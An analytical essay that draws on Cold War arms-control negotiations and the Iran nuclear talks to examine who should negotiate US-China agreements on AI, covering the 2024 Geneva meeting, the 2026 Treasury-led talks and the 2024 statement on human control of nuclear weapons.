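Paul Nitze, the American negotiator in Geneva, was 75 years old and had worked on nuclear strategy for most of his career. His instructions were narrow. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of oral histories, State Department official Peter Swiers recalls that the original draft told the delegation to propose zero and go home if the Soviets refused. Someone then added a phrase telling the delegation to listen to the Soviets, which Swiers thinks proved very important. Nitze later said that the president had authorised him to explore any possibility of significant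 movement.

In mid-July 1982, Nitze walked in the hills outside Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he brought four papers that he had not cleared with the White House or the State Department. The first explained why they needed a single package, the second stated assumptions about what each side would refuse, the third listed possible concessions, and the fourth contained fifteen elements of a compromise. The two men went through them sitting on a pile of felled trees.

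The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles, though it could modernise a limited number of older, shorter-range Pershings. By the figures usually given, the United States could have 75 cruise missile launchers in Europe and the Soviet Union 75 SS-20 launchers, and the Soviet Union would freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90. Each American launcher carried four missiles, so the United States would have 300 warheads in Europe against 225 on the SS-20s. The United States would deploy 272 fewer missiles than planned. The CIA's director put the number of SS-20s west of the Urals at 200 that November, so the Soviet Union would have to remove well over half of them.

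Nitze had looked at the concerns behind both sides' demands. Moscow demanded that the United States deploy no new missiles, but it especially feared the Pershing II, which was fast and accurate enough to threaten its leaders. Cruise missiles took much longer to arrive. Washington demanded that Moscow give up all its SS-20s, but a large cut combined with some American missiles in Europe would have met much of its concern. Accounts differ on the British and French forces. Thomas Graham, a lawyer on Nitze's delegation, remembers that they would not count, while according to the biography, Nitze assumed in his papers that the United States would consider some compensation for them.

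Both capitals refused. Graham says the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first favoured the package and Reagan was "positively inclined" toward it. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the zero option, had been out of town. When he came back, he had Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ask for another meeting and argue against the deal, and Reagan turned it down. Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "an inveterate problem solver". Graham admired Nitze and the deal and was speaking almost twenty years later, but Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, from the period, also credits Perle and Weinberger with turning the decision against it.

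The opponents had serious arguments. Swiers objected that nobody could count mobile missiles reliably. With a limit of zero, a single sighting would prove a violation, but with a limit of 75, it would reveal almost nothing. He also worried about the allies, who had committed themselves to the zero option at American insistence. A few years earlier, President Carter had embarrassed the West German chancellor by suddenly abandoning the neutron bomb, which the chancellor had reluctantly defended. A White House official, Richard Boverie, warned that Nitze had gone far beyond his instructions and that the allies might accuse Washington of double-dealing.

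Nitze's neglect of politics at home explains only part of the failure. Secrecy left him without supporters who had helped to design the package, and the Pentagon had no stake in it. But if he had consulted Perle first, Perle might have stopped the walk from happening. Agreement in Washington would not have been enough anyway. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that Moscow also repudiated the scheme. The magazine guessed at the time that Soviet leaders hoped to do better by holding out for no American missiles at all. Even after meeting Kvitsinsky twice a week for more than eight months, Nitze could not know what the Kremlin would decide.

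Nitze also misjudged the third states, the Western European governments. He hurried because he expected them to lose their nerve before the missiles arrived. But the West German parliament approved the deployment in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out the next day. Edward Rowny, who led the parallel American talks on long-range missiles, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that "Nitze was wrong". Brookings (2016) attributes NATO's resolve partly to constant consultation, through which the allies helped to shape the American positions. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) calls the early rounds of the Geneva talks "ritualized time-fillers" while everyone waited to see whether NATO would hold together.

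In March 1983 Reagan offered an interim deal that would have left both sides with equal numbers of warheads rather than none, which was close to Nitze's general approach. The final treaty of 1987 did go to zero, eliminating 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles. The refusal of 1982 therefore did not prevent a better agreement later, though that agreement also needed a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whom nobody in 1982 could have counted on. The episode is good evidence that skilled negotiators can find a package their governments have missed, but much weaker evidence that the governments were wrong to refuse it.

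### What researchers have measured

Famous cases cannot show how much diplomats matter on average. Evan Haglund's *Striped Pants versus Fat Cats* (2015) compares career diplomats with the donors and associates whom American presidents appoint as ambassadors. Haglund measured performance using the State Department inspector general's reports on embassies, and found that political appointees generally did worse. But these reports mostly cover how an ambassador leads and manages a mission, which someone can do well without ever negotiating an arms agreement. Presidents also tend to send political appointees to comfortable posts in friendly countries, so the two groups face different problems.

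Ryan Scoville's *Unqualified Ambassadors* (2019) covers the credentials of more than 1,900 nominees, from Reagan's presidency through Trump's first term. Career diplomats were on average better prepared than political appointees, for example in languages and knowledge of the region, but this doesn't show how much preparation improves results. In favor of political appointees, Michael Goldfien argues in *Just Patronage?* (2023) that knowing the president personally can make an ambassador more useful to a host government. The same could be true of Bessent in the talks with China.

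In *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (2021), Matt Malis found that turnover among American ambassadors increased the risk of a military dispute and reduced American exports to the host country. Governments sometimes withdraw ambassadors because relations are already bad, so a simple comparison of countries with and without an American ambassador would be misleading. Malis instead used the State Department's rotation schedule as a natural experiment. The department normally rotates ambassadors about every three years, so some leave on schedule regardless of the state of relations.

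This is the best evidence here that individual diplomats affect what happens between states. It does not show which of their skills is responsible, because a new ambassador lacks the old one's contacts, knowledge of the country and standing in Washington all at once. The effect may be smaller between the United States and China, whose presidents and ministers deal with each other directly.

Daniel Druckman's *Turning Points in International Negotiation* (2001) traces 34 negotiations on security, trade and political questions. For each turning point, Druckman recorded what set it off (an outside event, a new idea about the substance or a change of procedure), how sharply the talks changed course, and whether they then moved toward agreement or away from it. Turning points in security talks usually followed outside events. The missile talks of the 1980s fit this pattern, since Gorbachev's rise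 advanced them more than anything that happened in Geneva. In trade and political talks, turning points came more often from ideas and procedures inside the negotiation.

If AI talks follow the security pattern, diplomats may spend years preparing texts that governments adopt only after an accident or a change of leader. If they are more like trade talks, good ideas from negotiators could bring progress sooner. No one can yet tell which pattern AI talks will follow, and it may differ between nuclear command and the testing of commercial models. Druckman also did not compare skilled negotiators with unskilled ones in otherwise similar talks.

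None of this research covers negotiations on AI. It does not show, for instance, whether different American diplomats would have got more from the 2024 Geneva meeting, where the Chinese delegation's instructions may have ruled out any concessions. The official US-China talks on AI have also had too few rounds for anyone to estimate the effect of who took part. It is reasonable to expect from these studies that experienced diplomats help, but they don't show by how much.

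### Which skills need technical knowledge

Diplomats read the other side's instructions and win agreement at home in much the same way for AI as for missiles. They have more people to consider, because laboratories and chip companies can block a deal in practice, but they still have to find out who must approve it and what each of them wants. They also use familiar methods to build support among third states, though some technical knowledge helps. An American diplomat who asks the Dutch government to restrict the servicing of chipmaking machines in China, for example, should know how long the machines would run without it.

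Telling positions from interests is harder without technical knowledge. A Chinese request for "access" to American models could mean permission to use them over the internet, which the United States could withdraw at any time, or copies of the weights, which it could never get back. A diplomat who does not know the difference may refuse a minor concession or grant a major one. The undefined term "human involvement" in military decisions poses the same problem. It could mean that a person approves each strike, or that a person approves a set of rules in the morning and leaves the system to apply them all day.

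Packaging depends even more on technical facts. Nitze's trade made sense only because he knew how the Pershing II differed from a cruise missile, and Swiers objected to it because mobile missiles are hard to count. The designer of an AI package needs to know which concessions a government can reverse, since that could decide which step should come first.

Burns argues that diplomats should learn new technical skills "on top of a solid foundation, not instead of it". They will also need specialists in the delegation for negotiations on AI, since few people can both judge a claim about model weights and guess which ministry in Beijing is behind it.

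## Who should negotiate: leaders, diplomats and technical experts

A delegation needs the authority to commit its government and the expertise to understand the commitment. Few people have both. A president can commit the government but has no time to learn how a laboratory tests an AI model, and the engineer who runs the tests has no authority to make promises on its behalf. Governments deal with this expertise-authority gap by combining people who have one or the other, and the United States did so in very different ways in its talks with the Soviet Union and with Iran.

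### Two channels in the SALT talks

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, opened in November 1969. Gerard Smith, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led a delegation that included Nitze, an Air Force general and the physicist Harold Brown. They met a Soviet delegation under Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, alternately in Helsinki and Vienna. Meanwhile Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was negotiating over the same weapons in Washington with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, through a backchannel he kept secret from Smith.

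The formal talks had stalled because Moscow wanted a treaty on defensive missiles alone, while Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles at the same time. Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock in the spring of 1971 by agreeing that the two countries would negotiate a treaty on defences alongside some limits on offensive weapons. Nixon announced this on 20 May, a day after Smith learned of it.

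Smith's delegation then drafted most of what became the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, including its limits on radars and its ban on defences based at sea, in the air or in space. This was slow technical work, and Kissinger largely left it to them. He kept control of negotiations over the numbers of offensive weapons, and made his worst mistake there by indicating to Dobrynin that the United States could accept a freeze with or without submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon very much wanted to include them, because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly and the United States was building none, but Moscow chose to leave them out.

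Kissinger got the submarines back into the agreement only after a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972, and with a ceiling that was generous to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines, compared with 710 on 44 for the United States. The agreement credited the Soviet Union with 740 such missiles, including those under construction, so it could add 210 more if it retired older ones.

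At the Moscow summit that May, Nixon and Kissinger settled the last disputes with Soviet leaders while Smith and his specialists waited in Helsinki. One was over how much the Soviet Union could enlarge its missile silos. The two sides allowed an increase of 10 to 15 per cent in a silo's dimensions, but did not specify in the text whether this applied to depth, width or both. A silo that is 15 per cent deeper and 15 per cent wider has 52 per cent more volume (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52), so it can hold a much larger missile.

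In fairness to Kissinger, the freeze and its unequal ceilings did not stop any submarines that the United States was about to build. Specialists in the room might not have won a better text on silos either, since Smith's delegation had tried for months to get the Soviets to define a "heavy" missile and failed. They would probably have noticed the arithmetic mistake, though. Neither channel produced limits on multiple-warhead missiles, an omission that mattered more in the end than either mistake.

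Smith called his memoir of the talks *Doubletalk*. His complaint was justified, but he could not have broken the deadlock of 1971 because he lacked Nixon's confidence, which Kissinger had. Secrecy caused the trouble. Kissinger could have kept the lead and still asked a submarine specialist about the consequences of his answer to Dobrynin.

### An expert on each side in the Iran talks

Technical experts joined the diplomats in the talks on Iran's nuclear programme. By early 2015 the diplomats, led by Secretary of State John Kerry and the Iranian foreign minister, Javad Zarif, were stuck on technical questions. Iran brought in Ali Akbar Salehi, the nuclear engineer who ran its atomic energy organisation, and the United States responded by sending its energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist. Both had been at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, Moniz on the faculty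 and Salehi as a doctoral student, but they had not known each other.

The Americans wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Breakout time depends on the number and efficiency of the centrifuges Iran runs and on its stockpile of partly enriched uranium. The stockpile matters more than a layman would guess, because enriching natural uranium to the level that power stations use takes around two-thirds of the work of reaching weapons grade. A negotiator who knows this can let the other side keep more centrifuges if it gives up most of its enriched uranium. In the final agreement of July 2015, Iran kept 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium but cut its stockpile from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. Iranian leaders could tell their public that enrichment would continue, and the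 Americans got a breakout time of at least a year.

Moniz and Salehi could make such trades because they were senior officials as well as technical experts. Moniz sat in the cabinet and could ask the national laboratories to check a proposal overnight. Salehi was a vice-president and a former foreign minister. The diplomats still handled the nontechnical questions, such as when sanctions would end. Moniz also defended the agreement before Congress, but his expertise could not win it the lasting domestic support that Burns thought it needed.

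It would be harder to do the same for AI. Both men accepted the same physics, so once they agreed on the numbers of machines and kilograms, they could calculate the breakout time. No similar formula links a country's chips or a model's test scores to the harm the model could do. Many of the Americans who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them. A government that gave one of them Moniz's role would have to worry about whose interests that person was protecting.

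### Geneva, 14 May 2024

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, they agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met for one day in Geneva six months later.

Tarun Chhabra, who was in charge of technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation to the AI talks with China. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) listed officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought people from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the office that runs the Communist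 Party's foreign policy commission. Neither government listed its defence ministry.

The foreign ministry said the agenda covered AI's risks, global governance and other matters that concerned either side. The newsletter Geopolitechs published the ministry's account with an English translation. Each delegation explained how its government saw the risks and what it was doing about them. The Chinese delegates argued that the United Nations should lead the governance of AI, and protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both sides recognised that AI brought both risks and opportunities, and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed in California.

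Watson's account overlaps with this one but leaves out the Chinese protest and the United Nations. She called the discussion "candid and constructive", and "candid" in a diplomatic statement usually means the two sides disagreed. By her account, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), and stressed the need to keep communicating. The Chinese ministry did not mention the accusation of misuse. Neither government announced an agreement or a date for another meeting.

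### Why Geneva produced so little

Each government's main complaint is on record, but accounts differ on whom the two governments sent to the dialogue. McGuire and the Brookings authors say that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, agrees and argues that China's use of diplomats in place of engineers "greatly limited the substance of the dialogue". A briefing from the Asia Society, an American organisation that studies relations with Asia, instead blames generalists on both sides.

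The lists of agencies do not fit the charge against China very well. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology or the economy at home, and one of them, the Cyberspace Administration, regulates the country's public AI services. But the lists name agencies, not people, so the industry ministry may have sent either an engineer or someone from its international office. McGuire's former colleagues at the National Security Council took part, so he may know who spoke.

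The American delegation was not purely technical either. Chhabra had trained as a lawyer and Center as a historian. Both knew technology policy well, but neither had built AI models for a living. The Commerce Department may have sent specialists to support them, but the Asia Society seems to be right about the people who led the talks.

The delegates' instructions probably explain what happened at the talks better than their training does. A Chinese engineer ordered to protest against chip controls would have protested too. The Americans also used part of the day to accuse China of misusing AI, which McGuire's account plays down. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons, a commitment that took no technical expertise to understand. They could agree because both wanted to and had the authority.

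Technical expertise would have mattered more if the Geneva talks had reached methods for testing models. A diplomat who writes "exchange testing methods" into a text needs a technical expert to distinguish the methods that are safe to share from the details Singer would withhold.

Experts are useful even in talks that produce no agreement. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. If they are right, Washington should send people who can recognise a revealing answer. Beijing can learn from the Americans in the same way, so an expert who talks freely could disclose more than they learn.

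### The 2026 talks move to the economic officials

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to resume talks on AI. This time neither foreign ministry led. On 4 September Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the US side in the first formal bilateral AI talks of Trump's second term. 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), on a Chinese-language news site in Canada, relays that report and the Chinese foreign ministry's response, which was only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

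Bessent then said that Washington was open to discussing "shared risks", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September. That weekend, he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy, in New York. Bessent said that officials had resumed where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*).

Four days after the meeting, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that He and Bessent, as the two countries' leads, had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The same round covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. Beijing had already described the Geneva meeting as the first in an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, so the ministry was treating the Bessent–He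 talks as a new process rather than a second round of the Geneva dialogue.

At the Washington summit that followed, the presidents approved what the economic officials had prepared. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the terms were a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The officials who would staff the channel were still unknown in November, when the investor Stephen Wu asked "who sits at each end" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

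By then, American officials were describing the dialogue quite differently. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, reporters asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether serious talks on AI safeguards had taken place since September. He said he knew of conversations "sort of at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports. The two statements are compatible, since specialists often prepare a text before ministers meet, but Rubio did not sound closely involved in the talks.

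Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xi said at the meeting that communication between the two countries' teams should "keep pace", in the wording of Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*.

It is less clear whether the formal round promised for November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives the date as 27 November and describes preparations under the trade mechanism, with the two teams meeting online and in person to settle the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the round as due that month. Neither government is known to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th, so it may have taken place quietly, been postponed or been reduced to a call between officials.

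Abiri wants the next round of talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would be harder to negotiate than an incident channel because the two governments would have to agree on which tests count and who checks the results. Bessent and He could decide to seek such an agreement, but they would need help writing it.

### What each agency can promise

Several agencies in each capital hold part of the authority that an AI agreement would need. The table shows what the main ones can deliver and where each falls short.

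| Body | What it can deliver | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Trade and financial concessions, with Trump's backing | Does not test frontier models |
| US State Department | Drafting, embassies, contact with allies | Does not control chips or AI companies |
| US Commerce Department | Chip licences, and model tests through CAISI | CAISI relies on companies' cooperation |
| Pentagon | Rules for American forces | Cannot speak for civilian AI |
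| US Energy Department | Laboratories that know nuclear weapons | Has no public role in these talks |
| Vice-Premier He's team | Economic and trade commitments | Does not command the military |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Official statements, work at the United Nations | Does not regulate AI companies |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules for public AI services | Deals mainly with services inside China |
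| People's Liberation Army | Rules for Chinese forces | Answers to the party's military commission, not to He |

Keeping a promise to warn the other side about a runaway AI system would involve several of these bodies. On the American side, a company would probably notice the problem first. CAISI might understand it, the White House would decide whether to tell Beijing, and someone from the State Department or the Treasury might deliver the warning. If Bessent promised a warning within 24 hours, keeping that promise would depend partly on people who do not work for him.

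Bessent has more influence over other departments than a treasury secretary usually has. Mint describes him as the lead American official on relations with China, and he and the National Security Council took charge of the November chip rule even though the Commerce Department issued it. That helps to close the gap, because the person talking to He Lifeng also shaped the policy that China complains about most. But Bessent's influence comes from Trump's confidence in him, so he could lose it if he falls out of favour, and the next treasury secretary may not have it.

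The departments also disagree in public. A week before the Shenzhen summit ended, Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for failing to put Megaspeed, a company under investigation over chip smuggling, on a trade blacklist. Asked afterwards whether the cabinet was divided over China, he said everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, says in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that Beijing recognises American agencies have "different practices" and is being patient while Washington decides what it wants. A Chinese negotiator who hears one thing from Bessent and another from the Commerce Department has good reason to wait before conceding anything.

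The gap is widest on military AI. Bessent and He can discuss it, but neither commands any forces, and only Trump and Xi can give orders to both the economic officials and the military. This may be why the November understanding on human involvement in military decisions came out of the presidents' own meeting, although the treasury secretary announced it. The two militaries hold their own regular talks, and their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but public accounts of that meeting do not mention AI. The understanding will change what officers do only if someone brings it to the people who write their rules.

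### R Street's case against a Treasury lead

A week before the May summit, the R Street Institute published a commentary that welcomed talks with China but objected to Bessent leading them. It argued that the Treasury is a sensible choice for tariffs and currencies but "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". Finance officials like verifiable targets and summit announcements. R Street feared that they would produce binding commitments on a technology they did not understand, and that American companies would honour these while Chinese companies did not.

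R Street supports this with two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the others had spent years designing their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but violated it by building a huge secret weapons programme while other members complied. R Street expects both problems to be worse with AI. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, but a count of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) is a poor guide to its abilities, and a research programme that broke a treaty would look much like one that obeyed it.

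Both examples are weaker than R Street suggests. The US Navy was below its treaty limits in the early 1930s because Congress had not paid for the ships, and did not authorise building up to the limits until 1934. The treaty shaped American ship designs, but it was not the main reason for the shortage. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, because he saw little military use for them, so the United States did not give up a programme it wanted in exchange for a Soviet promise. The Soviets did cheat for years without being detected, which supports R Street's narrower point that a treaty without inspection can leave many violations hidden.

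The best reply to the objection about the Treasury is that Bessent's job is to supply authority, and people under him can supply the expertise. He Lifeng is a vice-premier and a member of the Communist Party's Politburo. If Washington sent a laboratory director to meet him, Beijing would probably send one too, and neither director could commit their government. The Straits Times reports that Trump himself agreed to the dialogue when he met Xi in September, so He Lifeng has reason to assume that the president supports Bessent's promises. SALT I shows how much a negotiator with access to the president can achieve.

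R Street itself recommends crisis channels, voluntary norms and a search for shared concerns, and these goals need this sort of authority. Specialists could identify the concerns, but a crisis channel is useless unless senior people answer it, and a norm means little if leaders have not endorsed it.

This reply works only if the specialists are there and Bessent listens to them. The commerce ministry's account of the September round names only He and Bessent, whereas both governments published long lists of agencies after Geneva. Rubio's mention of technical conversations and UDN's description of preparatory meetings suggest that specialists take part, but it is not public who they are or whether they could stop a minister from agreeing to a badly worded sentence. The Moniz arrangement would be safer, with a named technical official who is senior enough to tell the treasury secretary no and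 who has a Chinese counterpart of similar rank.

A stronger objection than R Street's is that the trade mechanism exposes the AI talks to every trade dispute. Washington and Beijing now negotiate over AI alongside tariffs, minerals and aircraft orders, which also makes it easier to tie concessions on one issue to another, for better or worse. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than a month after Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. If the truce collapsed, the two governments could lose their main forum for discussing AI accidents when they trusted each other less than usual.

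### What is left for the foreign ministries

The State Department is less able to take over than it was in 2024. In July 2025 it laid off more than 1,300 people, including 246 Foreign Service officers, on top of those who had left voluntarily. The accompanying reorganisation abolished the separate special envoy's office that Center had led and moved the cyber bureau's security work to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. The department does not publish a count of the people who work on AI, so the loss is hard to measure. Some of the work continues under other names, but officials who had met the Chinese delegation in Geneva, and knew which of its members had been worth talking to, are difficult to replace.

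The department might have given up the lead even without the cuts. Trump prefers to deal with Xi through a few people he trusts, and Beijing has accepted this. The cuts matter more for the work done below ministerial level. Someone has to compare the Chinese and English texts, record what each side meant by a word, and tell the Dutch and Japanese governments what Washington is offering before it becomes public. Treasury officials can do some of this, but they also have tariffs to negotiate.

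China's foreign ministry has also lost influence. It led the delegation in 2024 and published the Chinese terms of the September 2026 agreement. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told the reporter to ask "the competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. A ministry running the dialogue would not normally refer such a question to another department, though Mao may have known the answer and preferred not to give it.

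The ministry still handles AI at the United Nations, and its embassy in Washington reports on American politics, so it has knowledge that He's team needs. It could also keep a conversation going if the trade talks broke down, but it would need a counterpart in Washington, and the American office that led in Geneva no longer exists as a separate unit.

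## Preparing and drafting words that both sides accept

Agreements between rivals often begin as an idea that neither government has proposed. Someone tries it out in private, officials turn it into a draft, ministries in both capitals cut it down, and leaders announce what is left. Diplomats may first show the other side a *non-paper*, an unsigned text they can disown. They put square brackets around words that one side has not accepted, and bargain until the brackets are gone. Then they compare the versions in the two languages line by line. When governments don't want a joint document, each publishes a *readout*, its own summary of the meeting, and the diplomats sometimes agree beforehand on sentences that will appear in both.

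### Trying out ideas in unofficial talks

A think tank or university usually hosts unofficial talks, on the understanding that nobody will repeat who said what. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, attended several such meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, she says people speak more candidly there because they do not have to reach a public consensus.

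Governments also use these meetings to test terms. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, says that after Beijing cut off military contacts in 2022, the Americans floated ideas in unofficial talks about how the contacts could resume, including "at what level, what the topics would be". They then took the results back into official channels and negotiated there. At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the contacts.

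If Washington had formally proposed talks between senior commanders and Beijing had refused, the Americans would have revealed what they were willing to accept and got nothing for it. A retired general can suggest the same talks over dinner, and either government can later deny that anyone made an offer. But this deniability makes the replies less reliable. An American who hears a Chinese professor welcome an idea has to guess whether the professor is speaking for a ministry, trying to impress one, or just being polite. Beran's government therefore treated the replies as a guide to what it should propose officially.

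Beran was describing her own work, so her account is good evidence that unofficial talks can convey specific terms. It does not show that the military contacts would have stayed suspended without those talks. Both presidents wanted a successful summit in 2023, and restoring the contacts was an obvious step.

### The Pugwash meetings and missile defence

The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. At a meeting in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that the superpowers should limit defences against ballistic missiles. Many of the Soviet participants found this perverse because they could not see what was wrong with shooting down a missile aimed at your own city.

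The Americans' argument was about how the other side would respond. Suppose a country wants to be able to land 1,000 warheads on its enemy, and the enemy builds a defence that stops three in every ten. The country now needs about 1,430 warheads to get 1,000 through (1,000 ÷ 0.7). If warheads are cheaper than interceptors, it will build them, and the enemy will have paid for a defence and be no safer. (The numbers are illustrative.)

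Soviet policy took years to change. When Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limiting missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the problem and that defence was moral. Yet by 1970 Moscow wanted a treaty on defensive missiles alone, and the two countries signed one in 1972. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives much of the credit to Soviet scientists who heard the argument at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, and took it to officials at home.

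Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. The US Senate narrowly approved an American missile defence in August 1969, and they could reasonably fear that it would work better than the one they were building around Moscow. The scientists are probably the reason Soviet officials already understood the case for a treaty when their interests began to favour one, but the scientists' influence does not explain why those interests changed.

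Pugwash's Soviet participants included senior members of the Academy of Sciences whom the leadership consulted on weapons, and some of the Americans had run weapons research for the Pentagon. The unofficial talks on AI, by contrast, include few people from the companies that build the models. Their participants may be better placed to discuss nuclear command than to work out how two laboratories could compare safety tests.

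Unofficial talks also need governments that will listen. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in talks run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told KPBS that such meetings can "buy time" and prepare for official ones, but cannot fill a gap in leadership. Some participants say the Trump administration engages with them less than earlier administrations did. The two sides also tend to raise different concerns, the Americans about cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and the Chinese about the stability of their political system and their dependence on foreign hardware.

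### How the 2024 nuclear statement came about

American diplomats first tried to get many states to adopt the 2022 American, British and French commitment on human control over nuclear weapons. In February 2023 they put a sentence based on it into the first version of the Political Declaration on military AI, but they had removed it by November. According to Breaking Defense, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said many states had welcomed the sentence but the subject needed "much more discussion". She did not want it to become a "stumbling block" for states willing to endorse the rest.

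By then the idea was also under discussion with China. Shortly before the Woodside summit, the China scholar Bonnie Glaser said that the White House was interested in engaging Beijing on limiting AI in nuclear command. A Hong Kong newspaper reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge to ban AI in both autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but the two leaders announced only that experts would meet.

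The next year went badly for official nuclear diplomacy. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western commitment. In July China suspended its arms-control consultations with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, discussed AI in Beijing in August. The statement followed on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, for the last time as presidents.

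Neither government has published the drafts, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed which words. There was no joint document, but the key sentence is almost identical in both governments' readouts, which suggests that officials had settled it before the presidents met.

### What the statement covers

In the White House readout, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout has the same commitment. In both, the leaders also stress the more general need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

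The general sentence seems to have come from Beijing. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already asked countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude to military AI. This is a little surprising, because Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment had told Breaking Defense that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged. Chinese diplomats apparently accepted the word in their own formula. The passage therefore looks like a simple exchange, with a Western commitment on nuclear weapons next to a Chinese phrase on everything else. Drafters often do this so that each delegation can show its ministries a sentence they recognise.

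The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, while the Western commitment of 2022 covered "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Suppose software reports that 200 missiles are on their way and recommends an immediate launch, and the president has a few minutes to accept or refuse. A human would still make the decision, as the Lima sentence requires, but nobody would have time to check the software's report. The Western commitment would also require humans to keep control of how the warning was produced.

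The statement does not cover conventional weapons, except through its general appeal to prudence. It does not define human control, legally bind either country or provide for another meeting. Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than China, was not part of it. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* says little further cooperation on AI followed until 2026.

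The commitment was still worth having. China had never before made it jointly with the United States, and a Chinese general who wanted to automate launch decisions would now have to argue for breaking the president's word. That benefit is modest because there is no public sign that any Chinese general wanted to automate those decisions.

### Who deserves the credit

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre and has taken part in unofficial (Track Two) talks on military AI, told KPBS that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

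MacCarthy and Schonander wrote for Brookings that only the timing and context of the announcement needed bargaining. If they are right, the talks mattered much less, because nobody had to persuade either government of anything important. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, took a similar view before the Woodside summit. He called human control of nuclear weapons "the lowest-hanging fruit" and thought that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to it.

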